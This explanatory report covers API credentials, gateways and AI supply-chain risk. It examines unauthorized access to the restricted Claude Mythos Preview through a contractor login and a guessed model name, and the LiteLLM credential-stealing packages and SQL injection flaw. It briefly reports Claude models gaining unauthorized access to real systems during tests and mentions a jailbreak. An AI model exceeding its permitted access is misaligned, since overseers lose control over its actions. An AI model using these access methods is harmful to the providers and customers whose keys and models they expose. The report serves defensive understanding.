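# How vendors and integrators expose the AI models they connect to

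## How outside companies come to hold access to a provider's models

A provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is a company that runs a large language model and sells or grants access to it. The model runs on the provider's own servers or on those of a cloud company that hosts a copy. Many people use these models through another company's product, such as an airline's help chat or a coding tool, and never deal with the provider. The company behind that product is an integrator, meaning it has built a provider's model into its own product. It passes users' words to the model and pays for the answers. To call the model, the integrator must hold a credential, a piece of data that the receiving servers accept as authorization for a request.

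Cloud hosts, business customers and contractors also hold credentials. A contractor that tests models or prepares data for a provider may work in a vendor environment, which is a set of computer systems for an outside supplier whose staff can use them to reach the provider's own systems. These credentials all sit on machines that the provider does not run, and the provider cannot see who has copied them.

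### One request from end to end

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's help chat whether she may bring a cello on board. She has signed in with a password, and her browser now stores a session cookie, a temporary token that it presents in place of the password. The airline stores the account record linked to that cookie. She neither has nor needs a credential for the model. *LLM in the Middle*, a survey of threats to such systems (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), describes the application as an intermediary that turns the user's input into a query, collects the model's response, processes it and shows the result.

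The airline's application also reaches the model indirectly. It sends the query to a gateway, software that sits between a company's applications and several model providers, stores the providers' keys and forwards requests. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway. As its *Virtual Keys* explains, an application presents a "virtual key" issued by the gateway. The application's server stores that key, and the gateway records it in a database, along with the models it can be used to call and the money spent through it. The provider's key, which unlike the virtual key works outside the airline, stays in the gateway's settings.

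The gateway now presents that outside key to the cloud host. If the host is Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service rents out models from several providers, the key can be either short-term or long-term, according to AWS's *API keys*. A short-term key lasts at most 12 hours. A long-term key lasts until an expiry date chosen by whoever creates it, and AWS recommends it only for trying things out. The airline, which runs the gateway in this example, stores the key in either case.

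The last step happens inside AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and the providers have no access to those accounts, to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. So if the airline has chosen a Claude model, Anthropic does not see the question about the cello. Anthropic also has no log of its own that would show somebody else using the airline's key, so AWS and the airline have to watch for that.

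Many integrators skip the gateway or the cloud host and send the provider's own key directly to the provider, but access works in almost the same way.

### What a key proves

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and an API key is a secret string sent with each request. In OpenAI's *API Overview*, the key goes in a header of the request, after the word "Bearer". The internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without having to prove anything else. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares a key to a credit card number, which is roughly right because anyone who has the key can run up charges that the owner is billed for.

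Authentication establishes who is sending a request, and authorization determines what that caller may do. NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Its *Glossary* defines authorizing as deciding to grant access, usually by automatically checking the caller's attributes. Web servers use different error codes for the two kinds of failure. Under the standard by Jones and Hardt, a server should return code 401 for an expired or revoked token, and code 403 for a valid token that doesn't permit the request.

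A bearer key identifies the account it belongs to, but not the person or program that sent it. Most of the protection therefore has to come from authorization, where the default settings can be permissive. A new OpenAI key has full permissions unless its creator chooses otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*. LiteLLM's *How Key-Based Auth Works* explains that an empty model list on a key imposes no restriction at the key level, although limits on the key's team or owner may still apply. An entitlement check, which tests whether the caller may use the requested model, can therefore run on every request without blocking any.

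A key can also carry permissions that nobody chose for it. A short-term Bedrock key has the same permissions as the identity that generated it. A LiteLLM key that belongs to an administrator can create and manage other keys unless someone limits it. These are inherited permissions, meaning access that a person, program or service has because of something it is connected to.

### Where keys sit

A program needs its key every time it starts, but the source code is a bad place to keep it because people copy and publish source code. Developers usually put the key in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system or cloud host passes to a program as it runs. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend this. On their own machines, developers often keep these variables in a text file named .env, and they have to tell the version-control software to skip that file so that the key isn't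 shared with the code.

Storing a key in an environment variable keeps it out of the source code, but any code running inside the program can normally read it. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault sold by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran test code in a closed-off environment, and it could read the file listing the program's variables. The file contained no key, because the vault adds the key to a request only after the request has left the program.

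According to the same paper, a user who puts a key into a conversation with an AI agent may leave copies in the conversation history, in logs, in the agent's memory, in code that it writes and in error messages. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address because servers are so likely to log it. AWS does not record Bedrock keys in its own activity log, but that does not keep them out of the customer's own logs.

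### Permission without a password

Keys suit a program that acts for the company that owns it. When one service needs to act for a person inside another, it usually uses an OAuth grant, which is permission from the user or an administrator to do so without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the main standard, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the printing service her password, it would have to store the password and could do anything she can on the site. She could shut it out only by changing the password, which would also shut out every other service that had it.

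A user can use OAuth to let a printing service access her photos on another site. She signs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. That server gives the printing service an access token with its own scope (the actions it allows) and lifetime. It may also issue a refresh token, which the printing service can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. An employee grants the same sort of access when she lets an AI assistant read her work calendar.

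This is better than sharing passwords, but the access token is commonly a bearer token, so a thief who steals it from the printer can do whatever the woman allowed the printer to do until the token expires. A stolen refresh token may extend that time. The damage depends mostly on how much access she approved.

### Four kinds of exposure

News reports of "stolen AI access" can refer to quite different losses.

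Anyone who steals a working key that can send requests to a public model can use that model at the key owner's expense. The thief could have opened an account and paid, but stealing the key makes the use free and puts the activity under someone else's name. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, a term that also covers reselling such access.

**Use of a restricted model.** Providers hold some models back from general sale, mostly because of the harm they could do if misused. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) limited access to that Anthropic model, which has strong hacking abilities, to an initial list of organizations. Unapproved users later gained access through a contractor. The practice has continued, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* marks Claude Fable 5.1 as open and Claude Mythos 5.1 as available only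 to some.

A stolen key sometimes gives this special access too, because the approval usually attaches to an account or part of one. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, lets approved security teams use models that refuse fewer hacking-related requests. OpenAI names the organization, workspace and API project in each approval, and forbids customers to extend the access to outsiders. For one of the models, GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI also requires each request to include an option that turns the programme on. Because that option isn't secret, someone with a key from the approved project could probably set it as easily as the security team does, but a key from another project of the same company should fail.

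Whether a key gives access to customer data sent to the model depends on what the account keeps. A simple question and answer may leave nothing to retrieve. But OpenAI describes a project as a workspace for files and other resources as well as keys, so a key with full permissions may give access to documents that the company has uploaded there. Anthropic's equivalent is called a workspace, and *Creating and managing Workspaces in the Claude Console* notes that a key cannot be moved out of the workspace where it was created.

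On Bedrock, what a thief can read with a customer's key depends partly on the customer's settings. One Bedrock interface can store responses so that the customer can fetch them later by an identifier, and AWS's *Data retention* lists storage as the default unless the customer has chosen zero retention. A thief would need the identifier as well as a suitable key. AWS also keeps prompts and outputs for the Claude Fable 5 models for up to 30 days so that its staff can review them for safety. If a customer has turned storage off, neither the customer nor a thief with its key can fetch those retained copies through that interface.

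**Model weights** are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever has them can run it without the provider. A stolen API key does not give access to them. It lets its holder send input and receive output, while the weights stay on the machines that run the model. On Bedrock, those machines are in accounts that even the model's provider cannot enter. To take the weights, an attacker would have to break into the provider's or host's systems, which is much harder than stealing a key. The loss would also be permanent, since nobody can revoke a copied file the way OpenAI can revoke a key within a few seconds.

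### An invented example

A developer at Tamarack Mutual, a fictional insurer, makes an API key for a chatbot that answers questions about claims and needs only one cheap model. She leaves the key's permissions at their default. The key belongs to a project that can call all 14 models in Tamarack's account, including a restricted model that the provider has approved for Tamarack's security team. The project also holds the 6,000 claim letters that the chatbot searches.

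The key starts out in an environment variable on the chatbot's server. Then the developer sends it to a contractor who is fixing a fault. She adds it to the build system, an outside service that assembles and tests each new version of the program. A week later, a colleague looking for another fault sets the program to write its full requests, including headers, to a log that support staff can search.

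| Where the key is | Who can use it | What they could reach without it | What they can reach with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's server | 3 administrators | The server and the claim letters | 14 models and the claim letters |
| Contractor's laptops | 2 programmers | The chatbot's code | 14 models and the claim letters |
| Build system | 12 Tamarack developers, and staff of the build company | The chatbot's code | 14 models and the claim letters |
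| Log | 26 support staff | Records of errors | 14 models and the claim letters |

If nobody is counted twice, that makes 43 people with access to the key, plus an unknown number at the build company. Anthropic warns customers that uploading a key to a tool like the build company's gives the tool's developer access to their account. The last column is the same in every row because a copied bearer key works as well as the original. Each of the 43 can run up Tamarack's bill, use the restricted model and read strangers' claim letters, but none of them can get any model's weights. They have this access without breaking into anything, and an intruder who got into any one of the four places would have it too.

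Two settings would have changed the last column, even with the same number of copies. OpenAI's *Admin APIs* lets a customer restrict a project to a list of named models, and an individual key can have narrower permissions than the default. With only the cheap model on the list and no permission to read files, the 43 could only have spent Tamarack's money on that model. If the key had expired within hours, most of the copies would have been worthless by the next day.

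Tamarack would also have trouble finding out who had misused the key. All four copies are the same string, so the provider's records show every call as the chatbot's. If Tamarack revokes the key to stop the contractor, the chatbot will stop working too.

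## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access reached through a contractor

In April 2026, a small group of people in a private chat channel reportedly used an AI model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. By their account, one of them had a working login from contract work, and the group guessed where to find the model.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, ranked current AI models above all but the most skilled humans at this work. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting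 to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine on its own, without human steering. Anthropic feared that such abilities in the wrong hands would make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive.

Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic had no plans to make this version generally available. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released any model of the same class, and it planned to refine them on a less risky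 model. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) described the purpose as giving companies a head start to fix their flaws before attackers exploited them.

Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so it was running on servers that outsiders could reach. Anthropic said participants could access it through its own API and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Any restriction has to hold on all four, and each company manages its own accounts and permissions. Contractors who test Anthropic's models had another means of access, which the announcement did not mention.

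### What Bloomberg reported and Anthropic said

Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and on documentation its reporters viewed. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord, and the channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models.

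Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* contains the longest public quotation from Bloomberg's article. As quoted there, the person who described the group's methods is also the person whose contractor access the group used. If that is accurate, nearly everything known about the method comes from a participant who had good reason to make it sound harmless. The documentation gives some support to the claim that the group had access, but Bloomberg's published summary does not make clear how many of the other details it supports.

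Anthropic has confirmed much less. A spokesperson told AFP that the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". AFP added that a small number of outside vendors help Anthropic develop its models. On 22 April the company told PYMNTS that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*).

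That statement is easy to misread as a denial. If the group did use Mythos, a server running the model answered their requests, and they would not have needed to enter any other Anthropic system. So Anthropic could have been right that its own systems were unaffected even if outsiders had been using the restricted model for two weeks. Anthropic also did not confirm the access, saying only that it was looking into a report of it.

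### The steps as the group described them

The group began with a legitimate login. According to the passages that Slashdot quotes, a company for which the source had done contract work gave the source permission to use Anthropic models and software for evaluating them. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. Evaluation often has to take place before a model's release, which would explain why a vendor environment could be used to reach unreleased models.

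The group also used bots to search unsecured websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub, for details that Anthropic and others had posted. Its members knew the format Anthropic had used for the online locations of earlier models. The source said a data breach had exposed such details at Mercor, a startup that helps several leading developers train their models. The group used that knowledge to make what the source called an educated guess at the location of Mythos, and this guess and the login together gave them access.

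A guess like this needn't be difficult, because the name "Mythos" was already public and the names that programs use for Anthropic's models follow a pattern. Fortune had reported the model's existence after Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a personal guide on mythos.one, gives "claude-fable-5-1" as the name for Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's API and adds the prefix "anthropic." for Amazon's service. Anyone who has seen a few such names could make a fair attempt at the next one. However, these names belong to a later, public model, and the locations inside the vendor environment may have looked different.

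Outside commentators soon added details that neither the group nor Anthropic had supplied. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe as saying that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group guessed a web address. Either account would fit Bloomberg's phrase "online location". On Anthropic's public API, requests for every model go to the same address, and the model's name is inside the request. If the group's access worked the same way, they would only have had to change the name. Other systems put the name in the address. Nobody has published the request that the group sent.

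*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, quotes IANS faculty member Jeff Brown, who lists "shared credentials" among the causes. This is plausible, since several people used the model and the report mentions only one contractor login. But the others might have used the model through a program the contractor ran for them, or the contractor might have given them new credentials. Each of these would have left different traces in Anthropic's logs.

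Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* made the boldest claim, that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor". Bloomberg's account doesn't support that. The Mercor details helped the group guess the format, but access also required a login, which those details did not supply. The group might also have found the format without Mercor, given how much else its bots were collecting.

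### The check that would have refused the request

Developers put a model's name into their programs, so it has to be easy to type, and it also ends up in documentation, logs and error messages. Providers therefore can't rely on keeping it secret. A long random name would have been much harder to guess, but it would have stopped protecting the model as soon as one tester pasted it into a public file.

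Web developers know another form of the same mistake, which security engineers call an insecure direct object reference. Suppose a customer of an online shop opens her invoice, changes the 1041 at the end of the address to 1042, and sees a stranger's invoice. The shop checked that she had signed in, but its mistake was failing to check whether invoice 1042 was hers, not numbering the invoices consecutively.

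For a model, the missing test is the entitlement check, which has to run on every request, after the server accepts the credential and before the model receives any text. The server identifies the company, project or person attached to the credential. It also identifies the model requested, which may have several names. It then looks for an unexpired entry that permits this identity to use this model, and refuses the request if it finds none. A careful server can also compare where the request came from with where the caller is supposed to be working.

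The server would normally refuse with code 403, which means the requester lacks permission. It may instead return 404, "not found", so that someone who is guessing doesn't learn that the model exists. Hiding the model's existence helps a little, but refusing the request matters much more.

An entitlement check can still be too coarse. Suppose a provider has hired outside testers for an upcoming model, "heron-5-test", and has also built "osprey-test", a restricted model that only a few security teams should use. Both names follow the same pattern, so anyone who knows that a model called Osprey exists can guess its name. The table compares three designs: one that checks only the login, one that also checks whether the caller may use unreleased models in general, and one that checks whether the caller may use the specific model requested.

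| Caller | Model requested | Login only | Login and general permission for unreleased models | Login and permission for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | osprey-test | Answered | Refused | Refused |
| Tester | heron-5-test | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Tester | osprey-test | Answered | Answered | Refused |
| Friend with a copy of the tester's key | heron-5-test | Answered | Answered | Answered |
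| Friend with a copy of the tester's key | osprey-test | Answered | Answered | Refused |

The general permission gives every tester access to Osprey on the day it goes onto the servers, even though nobody decided to grant it. This flaw is easy to miss because the permission does keep ordinary customers out. The check on the individual model prevents testers from getting this access automatically, but the friend can still use Heron 5 because a copied key carries the tester's real permissions.

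The Mythos case looks most like the general permission. A Slashdot commenter with no inside knowledge guessed that Anthropic had relied on membership of a technical-preview group that it also used for other things. One detail in Bloomberg's report fits that guess. Its source said that the group that had reached Mythos could also use "a slew of other unreleased" Anthropic models, which would be odd if the only error had been a wrong setting on Mythos. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the contractor may have been properly assigned to test some of those models.

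Alternatively, a check on each model may have existed, and Mythos may have been on the contractor's list, either by mistake or because the vendor was supposed to test it. The guess counts against this, since testers are normally told a model's name. If Mythos was on the list, the check would have approved the request, and the failure was that a contractor let other people in. Only Anthropic or the vendor could settle this, by looking at the permissions attached to the login on 7 April.

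A restriction also has to apply everywhere the model can be reached. Amazon gave only listed organizations access to Mythos Preview on its own service, but that list would not have blocked a request made through a vendor environment.

### What harm followed

Nobody has reported an attack that used the group's access. The source told Bloomberg that the members were interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them", and that they had sent Mythos no prompts about cybersecurity. The passages that Slashdot quotes describe them building simple websites. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, also records no direct harm. It adds little evidence, because the OECD bases the database's entries on news coverage and labels the summary as AI-generated.

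In the terms of the previous section, this was use of a restricted model, and the monetary value of what was taken was small. Anthropic's listed price for participants was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). A simple website that took 20,000 tokens to write would cost $2.50 in output. No one has reported that the group obtained the model's weights, although Fortune's headline described the users as "leaking" the model, which might suggest that a copy was circulating. The group could send requests to the model, which Anthropic could have stopped by closing the login.

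According to the source, the group chose tasks such as websites to try to avoid detection. A system that looks for hacking requests would have had little to detect. An access check on each model would have refused the first request regardless of its content, and could have alerted someone that a tester was requesting Mythos.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) later noted that theft or misappropriation of business customers' credentials is difficult to detect unless someone can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic was introducing a monitoring product, so it had a reason to stress this difficulty, and it was writing about customers, not contractors. Still, if the two weeks of website-building went undetected until Bloomberg called, which is unknown, they would be a good example of the difficulty.

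David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, then "it's already been breached by China", but gave him no evidence beyond the Discord case. It's reasonable to expect a state with skilled hackers to try, but the Discord group had an insider's login, and Lindner did not show that China had one.

The suspicion returned in June, when the US government directed Anthropic to limit Mythos and its consumer version, Fable 5, to US citizens. Citing a single unnamed source, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the suspicion involved a jailbreak (a way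 of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Amazon had discovered. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. No published evidence connects any of this to the Discord group or the vendor environment.

### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic seems to have published no later account of the cause, the scope or the changes it made in response. VKTR noted in April that the company had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the users got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly identified the vendor, and that is still the case.

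Anthropic changed who could use its restricted models, but it did not present the changes as a response to the April case. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations, each of which had to meet its requirements before joining. In October, Anthropic moved each existing member into one of three access tiers in a larger programme for security professionals. Both changes concern which organizations Anthropic approves. As far as anyone has reported, the Discord group never pretended to belong to an approved organization, so stricter vetting of partners would not have kept it out.

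Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August, responds to events other than the April access. In tests that Anthropic reported in July, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a wrong setting in a third party's test environment let them onto the internet. That was also a failure in an outside company's environment, but the April incident involved people gaining access to a model.

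### Ordinary supplier risk, or a higher duty

Brown, in his assessment for IANS, called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and "supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume". Based on the reported facts, he is right about the method. A predictable name, a contractor with more access than the job required and a system that stopped checking after login could have exposed payroll records or an unreleased film in the same way. The breach did not require an attack on the model itself, such as a cleverly worded prompt.

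Lindner thought that some leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. As an invented example, if 2,500 people had access and each had one chance in a thousand of letting in someone unauthorized, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%. Moderate changes to those figures still leave a leak likely. His argument is a good reason to expect other leaks, but it explains this one poorly, because the reported route ran through a contractor who did evaluation work, not through the approved companies. Anthropic could have closed that route without removing any Glasswing partners.

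Other commentators put more weight on the model behind the login. The Next Web saw the incident as a warning against relying on vendor environments instead of technical controls to restrict a powerful model. EM360Tech argued that identity and vendor controls have to keep pace with a model's capabilities, or the model becomes easier to misuse than its owner expects. Schappert's *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (2026) raised the concern that the next people to get in the same way could be criminals. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) questioned how well a limited rollout works as a precaution, and pointed out in its headline that hobbyists had the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

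These views conflict less than they seem to, because Brown was explaining how the group got in, while his critics were asking how much care the model deserved. The group's ordinary method also makes Anthropic's position harder to defend. If the group had invented a new kind of attack, Anthropic could have said that nobody was ready for it. But checking whether a caller may use a model is an old, well-understood practice that takes few resources, and Anthropic had itself announced that the model was dangerous enough to need a restricted release.

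A supplier's mistake also does more harm here than with a model on general sale, where an unauthorized login mostly means an unpaid bill. The restrictions on Mythos Preview were meant to keep certain people from using it for a while, and one mistaken permission could give access to whoever found it. The partners did not necessarily lose their head start. According to Anthropic, they had found over 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and a few people building websites would not have interfered with that work. But Anthropic had no control over who found the opening first, and if the source's account is accurate, the people who did were hobbyists only by luck.

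Providers still have good reason to use contractors, because someone has to test a dangerous model before its release, and outside testers may catch what a provider's own staff miss. But to keep a model restricted, the provider has to approve each tester for each model separately, and no tester should have access to a new model by default. This takes some administrative work whenever a test begins or ends. The risk that Lindner described would remain, because an approved engineer at a partner company could pass every such check and then lend a friend her login.

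## LiteLLM: one gateway that stores many providers' keys

The login in the Mythos case gave access to one provider's models. A company that uses several providers often keeps all their keys in a gateway, where a single break-in can expose them all. LiteLLM, the gateway in the airline example, had this problem twice in the spring of 2026. In March, attackers tampered with its installation package. In April, its developers disclosed a flaw that let a stranger read its database.

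### What a gateway is for

Every provider has its own keys and its own bill, and many have their own request format. If a company runs 30 applications that may each need models from four providers, its developers have to manage up to 120 copies of provider keys. With a gateway, all 30 applications send their requests to one address in one format, and only the gateway holds the four provider keys. LiteLLM offers a single interface in OpenAI's format to more than 100 model providers, according to *AI Gateway Exploitation* (2026), an analysis by the security company Brandefense.

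Each application gets a virtual key to use in place of the providers' real keys, and the administrator can set a budget and a rate limit for it. If one application leaks its virtual key, the administrator can delete that key while the other 29 applications keep working. Tamarack Mutual, the insurer in the earlier example, could have given its chatbot, its contractor and its build system a virtual key each, and its records would then have shown whose key was used for each call. An outsider who steals a virtual key can use it only if they can also reach the gateway over the network.

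All this limits the damage when an application leaks its key. But a break-in at the gateway does more damage than before, because keys that used to be scattered over many programs are now in one place.

### What an intruder finds inside

Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, described the contents of LiteLLM's database in *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026). One table holds the virtual keys, including the master key that controls the gateway, and another holds the credentials for the providers. A third can hold the gateway's environment variables, which typically include the database's own password. Clark wrote that a single row of the credentials table often contains an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon Bedrock.

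An intruder who can run code inside the gateway can get the keys without reading the database. The gateway must put a real key on every request it forwards, so the running program must have each key in readable form. Brandefense points out that anyone who can run commands with the program's rights gets all the keys at once, without moving to another machine or gaining further privileges. Encrypting the database doesn't prevent this, because the program must be able to decrypt it.

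A gateway can also leak keys without an intruder. In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM described a logging bug that could copy request headers, including keys, into spending logs and monitoring records. Administrators with access to those logs could read the keys.

### March: the tampered packages

Developers usually install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site that hosts Python software. Attackers uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. They added version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*.

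LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both contained a program that searched the machine for secrets and sent encrypted copies to a web domain made to look like LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists its targets as environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. Willison (2026) also lists cryptocurrency wallets and users' command histories. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the program could steal secrets even if nobody started the gateway.

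The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to an exact version, so it picked up a copy that attackers had tampered with. Every step of the build shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing new releases in environment variables. Trivy didn't need those credentials but could read them, and the attackers used them to upload packages straight to PyPI.

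By Integrity360's account, researchers at FutureSearch found the malware at 11:48 UTC because a mistake in it made it keep starting copies of itself until their machine crashed. They reported it to PyPI. The attackers then tried to bury the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem and that the owner's account closed it as "not planned". Integrity360 attributes both to the attackers, who had taken over maintainers' accounts.

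Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM said PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says they were available for at least two hours. If FutureSearch made its discovery at 11:48, the first package had already been up for 69 minutes, so 40 looks too low. The difference matters little for users, because LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check.

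People could be affected without having chosen LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it as a component. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs) were not affected, because that image uses pinned versions. Customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service were also unaffected. Everyone who had run either bad version had to replace every secret on the machine, look for the leftover startup file, and search their build systems for other copies.

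The number of victims remains uncertain. Sonatype counted three million downloads of LiteLLM on a normal day. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that over 2,500 organizations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines may have lost credentials. These figures count places where the malware could have read credentials. That is a good reason to replace the credentials, but it doesn't show that anybody used them. Investigators later linked the campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two men as alleged members, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

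### Mercor

The best-known victim was Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers. At the end of March, Mercor attributed its breach to the LiteLLM compromise and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Its statement did not explain how the attackers got from a tampered package to Mercor's files. They probably used stolen credentials, since the malware collected cloud and database credentials along with model keys, and these could expose files unrelated to a company's gateway.

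The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the theft and published samples that reportedly included internal messages and support tickets. AI developers had reason to worry about their own information too, since a training contractor knows what its clients are trying to teach their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its training material had been exposed. Details from the breach reportedly helped the Discord group guess where to find Mythos.

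### April: a flaw that needed no login

The second event came from a mistake in LiteLLM's own code. When a request arrives, the gateway looks up the caller's key in its database. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, it pasted whatever the caller had sent into the text of the database command, so a caller could send text that changed the command. Programmers have known about this type of flaw, called SQL injection, for decades. LiteLLM adopted the usual remedy in version 1.83.7, which is to pass the caller's text to the database separately, as data.

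The mistake was in the step that checks keys, so an attacker didn't need a valid one. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and states that an attacker could read the gateway's database and might be able to change it. The record credits Tencent's YunDing Security Lab with the discovery, and LiteLLM received the report through a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws.

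Users who had followed LiteLLM's March advice were vulnerable. LiteLLM had advised them to go back to version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a verified later release, the first of which was 1.83.0. OSV lists both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 as affected. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff had also reported that, based on their investigation to that point, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. They had looked for signs of tampering and missed an ordinary programming error.

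LiteLLM published its advisory on 20 April. On 24 April, GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which feeds many companies' automatic alerts. Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and seven minutes later, a little over five days after LiteLLM's own notice. The "36 hours" figure therefore applies to companies that relied on those alerts.

According to Clark, the attacker went directly to the three tables with the most valuable secrets and ignored those listing users and teams. When one table name failed, the attacker tried the unusual capitalization that LiteLLM uses, which suggests that a person or an AI model had read the source code first. Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, and Clark called this an attempt, not a confirmed compromise. On 8 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been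 exploited, with a deadline of 11 May for fixing it, according to the official NVD record. No one has publicly established whose keys, if any, attackers took through the flaw.

Users got conflicting advice. In *Security Update*, their notice on the flaw, Dholakia and Jaffer told users to upgrade and, if strangers could have reached their gateway, to search the database's history for suspicious queries. They did not mention replacing keys. Clark recommended replacing every virtual key, master key and provider credential in any vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet, even without evidence of theft. Clark's advice is safer, because a database that wasn't recording its queries has no history to search, and missing a theft could be far worse than spending an afternoon changing keys.

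### Why upgrading is not enough

Upgrading fixes the vulnerability but doesn't invalidate keys that were already stolen. A stolen virtual key still works on the upgraded gateway, and by default LiteLLM accepts it from any internet address. A stolen provider key is worse because the thief can use it directly with the provider, bypassing the gateway's budgets and logs. The company may then see normal spending in LiteLLM but much higher charges on the provider's bill, which is why Clark told users to check their bills as well.

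| What the attacker has | Effect of upgrading the gateway | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Only the flaw | Ends the access | Upgrading |
| A copied virtual key | None | Deleting the key in the gateway |
| A copied provider key | None | Revoking the key at the provider |
| A program left on the server | None | Rebuilding the server |

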